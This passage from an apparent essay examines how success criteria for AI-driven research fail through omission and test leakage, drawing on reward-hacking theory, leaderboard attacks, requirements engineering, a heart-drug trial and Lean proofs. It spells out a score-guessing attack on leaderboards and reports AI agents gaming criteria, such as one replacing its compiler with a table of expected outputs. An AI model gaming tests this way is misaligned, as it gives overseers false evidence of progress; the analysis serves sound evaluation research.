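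Wang and Huang conclude that an agent will inevitably neglect unmeasured qualities to some degree, whatever the training method. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the evaluation influences the agent and covers only part of what matters, and it leaves the size of the loss open. Their more original argument is that evaluation covers a smaller share of possible faults as an agent gains tools. An agent with *T* tools can go wrong with each tool and with each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, there are *T* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2 things to check, or 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred. If evaluators can run five checks per tool, they cover 91% of these for ten tools but only 10% for a hundred. This calculation is weakened by its assumption that each check covers one thing, since a single test of a finished product can expose many faults at once.

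### Revising the criterion in time

One remedy in the omission model is to change the proxy as the work proceeds. At the start of the table, an extra thousand examples would help firmness or accuracy more than corrections, so the proxy should name only those two. At 3,000 each, extra examples would help all three equally, and the team should stop or rewrite the criterion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the proxy to name the attributes that currently matter most can guarantee improvement at every step, until the most important unnamed attribute matters as much as the named ones.

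The guarantee holds only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from an unnamed attribute only to spend them on a named one. Without that assumption, the safest policy is to switch the robot off at once. The person must also know which attributes matter most at each point, including those the current proxy omits, and the robot must not change too much between updates.

That last condition links the amount of human work to the speed of the agents. Each proxy is reliable only within some distance of the state for which a person chose it. If an agent moves at speed *v* and people review the criterion every *t* days, the agent can travel up to *v* × *t* between reviews, and this must not exceed the safe distance. Agents that work ten times faster need reviews ten times as often. In this model, faster research creates more work for whoever revises the criteria, though that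 need not be a person.

### When a proxy can't be gamed

A team might hope to avoid this revision by choosing a proxy that is safe however hard an agent optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows when such a proxy exists. A proxy is hackable if one policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

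Their main theorem is that only two kinds of proxy are unhackable over the set of all policies, including ones that act partly at random. One gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. The other ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so writing it is as hard as writing down everything people want. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also holds for any set of policies that includes every small variation on some policy. The policies that score close to the maximum form such a set, so considering only those doesn't help.

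A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless the proxy's weights are a positive multiple of the true weights, an agent that can make any small change to its behaviour can raise its proxy reward while lowering its true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean a given room. It becomes hackable if the robot may also clean a room half the time. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 on average but scores 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1, so the worse policy has the higher score.

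The theorem doesn't apply when the agent must choose from a finite list of policies. In that case, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, as long as the policies don't all behave alike. However, the proof finds the proxy by adjusting the true reward, so it doesn't help a team that can't write down the true reward.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it slightly misranks a single pair of policies, even if no agent would ever find them. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that a given agent will game a given criterion or that users would notice if it did.

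### How scores give away a test

Leakage can ruin a test even when it measures the right thing. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and each person who submits answers learns only the percentage they got right. An agent that knows nothing about the subject can use those scores to appear about 60% accurate.

1. The agent submits 400 sets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√4,000, or 0.79 percentage points.
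2. Whenever a set scores below half, the agent flips every answer in it, so that 49.2% becomes 50.8%. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. The 400 sets therefore now average about 50.63%.
3. For each question, the agent takes the majority answer across the 400 sets. On average 202.5 of them are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right whenever more than 200 are, and the chance of that is about 60%.

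In general, with *k* random sets and *n* questions,

apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2*k* / π*n*))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With 1,600 sets, the agent would reach 69%. On new questions it would be back at 50%. For an answer sheet written without seeing any scores, 60% on 4,000 questions would be overwhelming evidence of skill, more than 12 standard deviations above chance.

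In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a version of this attack that throws away the low-scoring sets instead of flipping them. That version would reach about 57% here. They simulated it on a leaderboard like those of Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions. The attacker's score on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard improved steadily, while its accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed near 50%.

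Honest researchers can also inflate their scores by reusing a test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 attributes that had no connection to the label. Following a common practice, the analyst picked the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets of records, then combined the best 500 into one predictor. It scored over 63% on the test records, although no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was too high because the analyst had used the test records both to choose the attributes and to grade the predictor.

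### Giving away less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard reveals. If a new submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Among 400 random sets of answers, only six or seven on average will beat every earlier one, so the attacker learns something useful from a handful of submissions instead of all 400.

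With scores between 0 and 1, the Ladder's published best score differs from the true best by at most about

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

times a constant, with high probability. Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, ten times as many submissions require less than half as many questions again. An ordinary leaderboard under attack would need ten times as many. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*).

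These guarantees assume that the test questions are a random sample of the cases people care about. They cover only the best score, because the Ladder doesn't reveal the score of a submission that falls short. The error bound is also loose. For 400 submissions and 4,000 questions, the formula gives 0.15 even without its constant factor, which is already more than the error the attack caused. In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the Ladder's error was much smaller than the bound.

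A newer version, in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), gives more useful numbers. It tells the agent only whether each submission set a new record, so the agent's knowledge of the test is a short string of yeses and noes, and one can count the possible strings. With 5,000 test items, 50 submissions and at most seven records, the first record's score is within 2.4 percentage points of its true value and the seventh's is within 4.7. The bounds for all seven records hold together with 95% confidence.

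The Ladder's protection also depends on participants not pooling what they learn from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that with *M* accounts, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *M*. A company that runs many agents on one problem should therefore give them a single shared Ladder.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout answers every query instead of only reporting new best scores. The researcher can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program. When the researcher submits a predictor, the program compares the predictor's accuracy on the two sets. If the two figures agree to within a threshold, the program returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than that, the predictor has probably overfitted, so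 the program returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget *B*. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

To keep *m* answers within τ of the truth, with a probability of failure of at most β, the held-out set needs a size of order

(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × √*B*

if we leave out a slowly growing factor. A researcher can therefore ask an enormous number of questions but can be caught overfitting only a limited number of times. The guarantee again requires the held-out data to be a random sample. In the simulation with the meaningless attributes, the program stopped the analyst from overfitting, though with less noise than the proof requires and with answers that could be off by four points.

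Neither remedy fixes a test's omissions. The chatbot that never changes its mind would pass the sycophancy team's script even with entirely new questions, because the flaw is in what the script tests.

### More criteria, more leakage

Adding criteria to fix omissions makes leakage worse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) extends the Ladder to tests with several criteria, which users may weight however they like. A submission to a test with one criterion reveals information about the test only if it sets a record. When there are several criteria, a submission can set a record under one weighting but not another, so many more submissions reveal information.

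For any fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for *k* submissions still grows like log *k*. But once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*, the test size has to grow like √*k*, as it would if the leaderboard had to estimate every submission's score accurately and not only the best one's. For a million submissions, log *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000. Between these extremes, the required test size rises exponentially with the number of criteria.

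Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two existing models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, it also saw the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The final system came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials with the overall score and 95.2% with the separate scores, but it never came first on the held-out questions.

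Requiring a margin of improvement reduces false winners. On one benchmark, a margin of half a percentage point cut their rate to 8.4% with the overall score, but only to 66.8% with the separate scores. These rates come from deliberate attacks with at least 2,048 submissions each, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem.

A team can reduce the conflict between the two cures by testing for many attributes, combining the results in a fixed weighted average, and showing agents that score only when it sets a new record. In Allouah and Duchi's theory, such an average counts as one criterion however many benchmarks it includes. But agents will then know less about what to fix, so they may make slower progress.

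### Why many tests have lasted for years

Despite these theoretical concerns, researchers have reused some machine learning benchmarks for years without making them useless. Bertran and colleagues summarise the main evidence, which comes from two 2019 studies. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models did worse on the new images, but gains on the old tests generally came with gains on the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little serious overfitting.

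One explanation is that researchers try ideas rather than random guesses, and good ideas can be stated briefly. The answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions take 4,000 bits to write down, and an idea like "use a larger model and train it for longer" is too short to encode them. Blum and Hardt add that researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi's result weakens this second explanation for tests with many criteria.

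Bertran and colleagues tested the explanation with Claude agents on eight datasets, ranging from census records to language modelling. When the agents saw only their scores, those scores stayed close to their results on a held-out test, even over several hundred attempts on some tasks. Replacing the score with a yes or no did no harm. The researchers also had an AI summarise each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens (short words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen a test score. The new agent matched the original result to within 5%, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

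The results changed when the researchers gave agents the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. For some tasks they also made the test smaller or added wrong labels, to reward memorising. The score was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents couldn't reproduce those gains from short summaries. Testing for this failure caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged six of the other 64, so it could serve as a practical check for overfitting.

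This is good evidence that leakage is slow when agents see only scores and look for general methods. It isn't evidence about omission, because the held-out items came from the same source as the test items and the score was what the researchers wanted. Most research criteria measure their aims less closely than ImageNet accuracy measures the ability to recognise pictures.

The proxy's worst errors also affect how hard an agent can safely optimise it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a proxy score as the true goal plus an error. If extremely good results are more common than extreme errors, selecting only the very highest scores does pick good results. As extreme errors become more common, selection first stops helping and then does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the goal and the error are unrelated. It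 finds that the kind of effect stays the same when extremes of both are rare. It also constructs a case in which large errors are common and lead to over-optimisation.

A few mislabelled pictures in a benchmark cause only small errors, so the benchmark can remain useful under a lot of optimisation. A flaw that gives an empty program full marks causes an extreme error, and an agent needs to find it only once. The SpecBench agent that replaced its compiler with a table of expected outputs exploited a flaw of this kind. Proxies therefore last longest when agents see little of the test, no single trick is worth much, and the proxy covers most of what people want. They also wear out sooner when agents iterate faster, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that AI agents iterate orders of magnitude faster than people. A test that would last people ten years will last about five weeks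 if agents use it in the same way but submit a hundred times as often.

### How quickly criteria need replacing

Criteria for automated research therefore need continual maintenance. Leaked questions have to be replaced with new ones of the same type. If the answers are easy to produce, a program can do this without anyone reconsidering the criterion. Somebody also has to notice when the criterion has left something out. Only this second task clearly needs judgment, so the prospects for a human role depend on whether leakage or omission becomes a problem first.

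A team could decide when to replace a test's questions by measuring how much of each score gain carries over to fresh questions. For example, if an agent's first 100 submissions raise its test score from 60 to 80 and its score on fresh questions from 60 to 79, 95% of the gain has carried over. If the next 300 submissions raise the test score from 80 to 88 but the fresh score only from 79 to 81, just 25% has carried over, and the test needs new questions. The team has to hide the fresh scores from the agents and from anyone choosing between methods, or the methods will become fitted to the fresh questions too.

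A similar ratio, the gain in the original aim divided by the gain on fresh questions, would measure omission. People who haven't seen the criterion would judge the gain in the aim from real use. If this ratio falls while the other stays high, new questions won't help and the team has to rewrite the criterion.

Bertran and colleagues' records are enough to calculate leakage for eight datasets, and the results suggest that a test weakens slowly when agents see only scores. There are only scattered clues about omission. In Anthropic's August study, methods developed against a single benchmark barely carried over to others that test the same weakness. None of these studies tracked the second ratio over a long run. Doing so would show how often a criterion needs rewriting and whether faster agents make rewrites more frequent.

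## Whether criteria can be complete before the work is done

A team that expects to rewrite its criterion several times might wonder whether it could get the criterion right at the start by thinking harder. Software developers have asked this for decades, because a program can do everything its contract specifies and still be useless to the customer. They study the problem in requirements engineering, the field concerned with how to state what a system must do.

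### Zave and Jackson's relation

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field a standard way of describing the problem in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The requirement, R, describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification, S, describes what the machine must do, using only things the machine can sense or change. Domain knowledge, K, describes what is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the machine. The job is done when

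S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and K. If the machine does what S requires, and the world is as K describes, the customer is certain to get R. S and K must also be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

In a later paper with Carl and Elsa Gunter, Zave and Jackson used the example of a hospital that wants to alert a nurse when a patient's heart stops. A computer can't sense that directly, but it can monitor the sound from the patient's chest and set off a buzzer.

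- **R:** a nurse finds out promptly when a patient's heart stops.
- **S:** if the sound from the chest stays below a set level for a set time, the buzzer goes off.
- **K:** when a heart stops, the sound falls below that level and stays there, and a nurse is always close enough to hear the buzzer.

The hospital's system can fail in three ways. If S sets the time at ten minutes instead of ten seconds, the alarm comes too late. If the only nurse on duty is at the far end of the ward, K is false and nobody hears the buzzer. R is wrong if the doctors wanted a warning while they could still prevent the heart from stopping. The machine meets its specification in all three cases, so testing it against the specification wouldn't reveal any of them.

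Someone can find the fault in S by reasoning, but has to inspect the ward to find the fault in K and talk to the doctors to find the one in R. Zave and Jackson accept that checks of K and R are informal, so the logical guarantee is only as reliable as somebody's judgment that K is true and that R covers everything the customer wants. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of research in the field, concludes that validating requirements depends heavily on knowing the domain.

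In research, the success criterion is S and the aim is R. The sycophancy team's 95% rule was a faulty S because it left out valid corrections, and nothing in K could make up for that. The rule also relies on K, for instance on the assumption that a model that stands by its answers to quiz questions will also stand by its opinion of a bad business plan. If that is false, even a perfectly drafted quiz won't show that the aim has been met.

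### The heart drugs that met their criterion

Doctors made a mistake of this kind in the 1980s. Cardiologists had long observed that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The extra beats seemed likely to set off the fatal rhythm disturbances. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, were very good at suppressing the extra beats.

- **R:** fewer people die from disturbances of heart rhythm after a heart attack.
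- **S:** the drug suppresses most of the patient's extra beats.
- **K:** suppressing the extra beats prevents fatal disturbances, and the drug does no comparable harm in some other way.

Researchers can test S on a patient in days with a heart monitor, but testing K means waiting for people to die. A pilot study that began in 1982 gave 500 patients one of four drugs or a placebo. The study was too small to show any effect on mortality, according to its record on Veeva, a website that lists clinical trials. If the patients were divided evenly, each group had about 100 people. At the death rates doctors found later, about eight people would die on one of these drugs and three or four on placebo, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

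The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was large enough to test K. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical research, doctors first looked for patients in whom at least one drug suppressed 80–90% of the abnormal rhythm. Only those patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, so every treatment in the trial had already met S. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients were dying. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report 3.6 times as many arrhythmic deaths on the drugs as on placebo in the interim results. They found this especially surprising because the patients were at only moderate risk.

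The final results came out in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant. The difference was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these extra beats doesn't improve survival and can increase mortality.

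The drugs did suppress the extra beats, so nobody had gamed the criterion, and a held-out test of S in new patients would have confirmed the good result. Moskowitz points out in *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, an essay on AI in science, that a perfect optimiser could have ranked both drugs as spectacular candidates. The usual warning signs (fainting, non-fatal rhythm disturbances and the need for a pacemaker) were equally common with the drugs and with placebo.

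The trial also didn't reveal which part of K was false. If the extra beats had merely been harmless, deaths would have been about equal in the two groups. The excess deaths show that the treatment did lethal harm, but in 1991 the investigators still didn't know how, so they could reject the criterion but didn't have enough evidence to write a better one.

Researchers don't measure R directly every time, even though it is what matters, because testing every treatment against mortality would be impossibly slow and dangerous, as Moskowitz explains. A proxy lets them try thousands of ideas cheaply before testing a few against the outcome itself. He calls the claim that progress on the proxy will advance the larger purpose a "transfer hypothesis", and K is that hypothesis here. The most careful drafter in 1982 could have written it down and marked it as untested, but it took a trial with 1,498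 patients to find out whether it was true.

### Learning what to ask for

The doctors knew what they wanted, but Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, thought that people who commission software usually don't. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he argued that the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. He thought customers couldn't specify a modern program completely and correctly until they had tried some versions of it, so he recommended making quick prototypes for them to react to.

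In *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer explained one way that choosing a design can reveal gaps in a specification, which the accepted method said to finish first. Their example was a machine that sorts packages by sliding them down branching chutes with a switch at each fork. The obvious specification is that every package reaches its own bin. But if two packages for different bins slide down too close together, the switch can't move in time and the second one goes the wrong way. The designers then have to decide how many errors are acceptable and what happens to a lost package. They have no reason to specify either until they have chosen chutes and switches, and a different mechanism might need different clauses.

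Automated researchers make this problem more common because they choose the methods. Suppose an agent reduces sycophancy by training the chatbot to ask users why they disagree. The team must then decide how many of these questions are acceptable, an issue that did not come up when it wrote the 95% rule.

Some criteria are hard to complete for a more basic reason, which software testers call the oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine the right output for a given input. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that many programs have no practical oracle, because people wrote them to find answers nobody knew. This is normal in research, where a team that asks an agent for a new material with some useful property can't compare the agent's answer with a list of correct ones.

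Testers have found ways to do without a full oracle. One is to have a second team write the program independently and compare the outputs, though both teams may make the same mistake. Another, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, is metamorphic testing. It checks a relation that must hold between several outputs when nobody knows any single output. For example, the sine of an angle *x* satisfies

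sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*)

If a program's values for the two sides differ by more than a small rounding error, it has a bug. The sycophancy team could apply the same idea to a fuzzy task by giving the chatbot a poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and requiring the same verdict. The team can write that test in advance even if its members disagree about whether the poem is good. Relations like these can rule out bad work but seldom establish that work is good, because a program that returns zero for every angle passes the sine test and a chatbot that praises every poem passes the poem test.

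### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched people's criteria change. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers test language model outputs. It suggests criteria, turns each into code or instructions for an AI judge, and has the user grade some sample outputs. It then keeps the versions that best match the user's grades.

The nine practitioners in the study often didn't know what they wanted when they started grading, although the design assumes that users do. Some added criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of failure, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and described it as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but find out what their criteria are by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person happened to see.

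A member of the sycophancy team might go through the same process. She starts by marking every change of answer as a failure. In the twelfth conversation, the chatbot keeps its answer but apologises so much that the user thinks it has backed down. In the thirtieth, it gives up a correct answer to a question that turns out to have two correct answers. By the end, she has added a rule about clarity and an exception for ambiguous questions, and she has to regrade the first eleven conversations.

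A study of nine people can show that drift happens but not how common it is. The study was also qualitative, so it didn't measure how much better the revised criteria were. In later work, Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues (2024) compared the criteria that domain experts, lay users and language models wrote before and after seeing a model's outputs, and concluded that experts should take part early. This suggests that experts know some of what to ask for in advance and need examples for the rest, since early involvement would help little if they could learn it only by seeing outputs.

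Revising criteria during the work can introduce bias, because a researcher who has seen the results may unconsciously change the definition of success to suit them. The heart trial is a good argument for setting criteria in advance. According to 2 Minute Medicine, its primary outcome was death, or a cardiac arrest that needed resuscitation, caused by a disturbed rhythm. With that measure agreed, supporters of the drugs couldn't claim success just because the extra beats had gone away. The investigators' assumption about the drugs was wrong, but their criterion allowed the trial to show it.

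Researchers can get most of both benefits by keeping a criterion fixed during each trial and revising it between trials. This is harder when agents run hundreds of small trials a day, because the team has to decide where one trial ends and the next begins. Moskowitz also worries that an AI system allowed to revise its own criteria may favour revisions that make success easier to demonstrate. He would let the system propose changes to its proxies, but would separate the roles of proposing, evaluating and approving them. The system's ultimate purpose and safety limits could change only through an authorised process outside it.

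### How mathematicians accepted 17 million lines

The best case for setting criteria in advance comes from mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems, which human experts check carefully.

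On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day.

They could do this because the criterion is short. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib's version amounts to this:

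for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½

To accept the result, people had to understand this statement and trust the software that compared the proof with it, but they didn't have to understand the proof. Lean breaks a proof into steps that each follow a fixed rule, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The length of the proof affects how long the computer takes, but the statement is one line whether the proof has a hundred lines or 17 million.

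Eight days before the proof appeared, Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) listed four questions to ask about any such result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn.

1. Is the statement right? It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and all got the same exported proof.
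3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Each question rules out a way to cheat or make a mistake. For instance, someone could hide the Riemann hypothesis among a proof's axioms and then derive it in one step. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an outside audit, found that the main theorems depend only on the three axioms that Mathlib uses throughout. The auditors also wrote out the hypothesis in full under a new name, in case the old name concealed something, and Lean accepted that version too.

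A bug in the kernel would be more serious, because an agent might find it easier to exploit the bug than to prove the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, although he hadn't seen an agent exploit one unless asked to. He had recently written a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that an independently written checker accepted it in less than half an hour. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

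In Zave and Jackson's terms, S is the formal statement, R is the theorem mathematicians have in mind, and K is the claim that Lean's definitions match what mathematicians mean by the same words and that the checkers work. Because this K is about definitions and software, rather than the human body as in the heart doctors' case, experts can examine it before anyone attempts a proof.

Even this criterion needed a revision. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the project's version has an arbitrary one there. Loeffler's first statement of the Riemann hypothesis didn't exclude *s* = 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that two other mathematicians pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary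 value had been 0, the function would have had a zero with real part 1, making the formal statement false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm, but the published version excludes *s* = 1 anyway. The mathematicians found and settled this problem by examining the statement, without a proof of the hypothesis.

### Proving the wrong statement

A checker can't test whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives an example of a statement that looks like this theorem but covers all natural numbers. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

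That mistake is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous errors are those that make a statement too weak. Suppose someone tries to correct the mistake by requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 but types "less than" instead. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem now covers no cases and is trivially true. An agent could prove it in a line or two, and every checker would rightly accept the proof.

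Lean code can also be correct but prove less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Of the 290 theorems that come with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

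Statements are hardest to check when they need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Xena describes two examples, which appear here with the Riemann proof.

| Theorem | Length of the Lean proof | What people need to read to check the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions | 17 million lines | About 20 lines, given Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
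| Hodge conjecture | No proof yet | More than 10,000 lines beneath the statement |

The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed swarms of AI agents to produce the proof in 24 days. When Xena's post appeared, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. The agents' success in proving the statement was by far the best evidence that it was right.

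The proof is evidence that the definitions are correct, because if a wrong definition had removed a real group from the list, the theorem would be false and the agents couldn't have proved it. But a definition that let in too much would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that mistake. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn more generally that formalising mathematics poorly is likely to do lasting damage.

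### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

Physicists faced the problem of a weak statement in autumn 2026. Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In late October OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof with Lean code, and a committee of five experts led by the physicist David Gross set out to check it.

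The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about one function that Mathlib already defined. Stating that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists requires defining what a quantum field theory is and what makes one Yang–Mills. The general rules for a quantum field theory aren't enough, since they also allow much simpler theories in which particles never interact. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee announced the release of the proof on 9 November.

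The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. In the committee's account, a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, and the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." One member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem more than 25 years earlier. That description gave experts a good idea of what to look for, but it wasn't a formal criterion that a computer could apply.

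The stronger tests came after the work, so the final criterion for one of the year's most important proofs wasn't complete in advance. It's hard to say whether it could have been. Given enough time, the experts might have written the same tests before seeing OpenAI's construction, but they had little reason to spend weeks translating the problem into Lean until the proof arrived. Anyone who writes a criterion before the work has to guess which details will matter, since these become clear from the finished construction.

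Mathematicians also want more than formal correctness. The committee found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on, an omission that no proof checker would detect. The First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI on unpublished research problems, has about 30 expert referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. If R also includes understanding why a theorem is true, the Riemann proof hadn't achieved R when the community certified the proof. The next day, Rubinstein's working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove outright.

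### From closed problems to open ones

Moskowitz borrows a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage to explain why fields differ. A small world is closed, with fixed rules and nothing relevant outside it. Go is a small world despite its enormous number of positions. Science takes place in what Savage called the grand world, where researchers don't know in advance which variables matter. To give a computer a score to optimise, they have to define a small world and hope that success there carries over. Moskowitz argues that the more of reality a model is meant to represent, the more it can leave out that matters, and any such omission can make a high score misleading.

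Most of the examples below are his, roughly in order from closed to open.

| Research | Criterion (S) | What else must be true (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Checkers accept a proof of the formal statement | Lean's definitions match the usual ones |
| Improving a chemical reaction | More product in a controlled reactor | The reaction behaves the same way in the factory |
| Predicting protein shapes | Predictions match shapes measured in experiments | Those shapes are informative about what proteins do in the body |
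| Modelling a cell | Correct predictions of how RNA levels change | RNA levels capture what matters about the cell |
| Treating ageing | Killifish, a short-lived species, stay healthy for longer | What works in killifish works in people |

A project's rank depends more on the project itself than on its subject. Quantum Yang–Mills theory ranks below the Riemann hypothesis, even though the result in both cases would be a formal proof. AI research projects span most of the range. Speeding up training code while it still passes the same correctness checks ranks near the top. Reducing sycophancy ranks much lower, because its K includes claims about how millions of users behave and what helps them.

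Near the top, people can finish the criterion before the agents start, and writing it may take very little of their time. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was ready more than a year before the proof and needed no changes. Lower down, somebody has to keep testing K while the agents work. Moskowitz suggests scheduled audits that compare progress on the easier measure with progress on a more realistic one, plus extra audits whenever progress stalls or predictions start to go wrong. If the two measures no longer agree, the team has to decide whether to search harder, change the criterion or develop a new test.

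Such audits help less when the more realistic measure takes longer. The sycophancy team could compare its quiz with real conversations every week. Researchers on ageing would have to wait decades to learn whether a treatment makes people live longer, and agents could spend that time optimising treatments that work only in fish.

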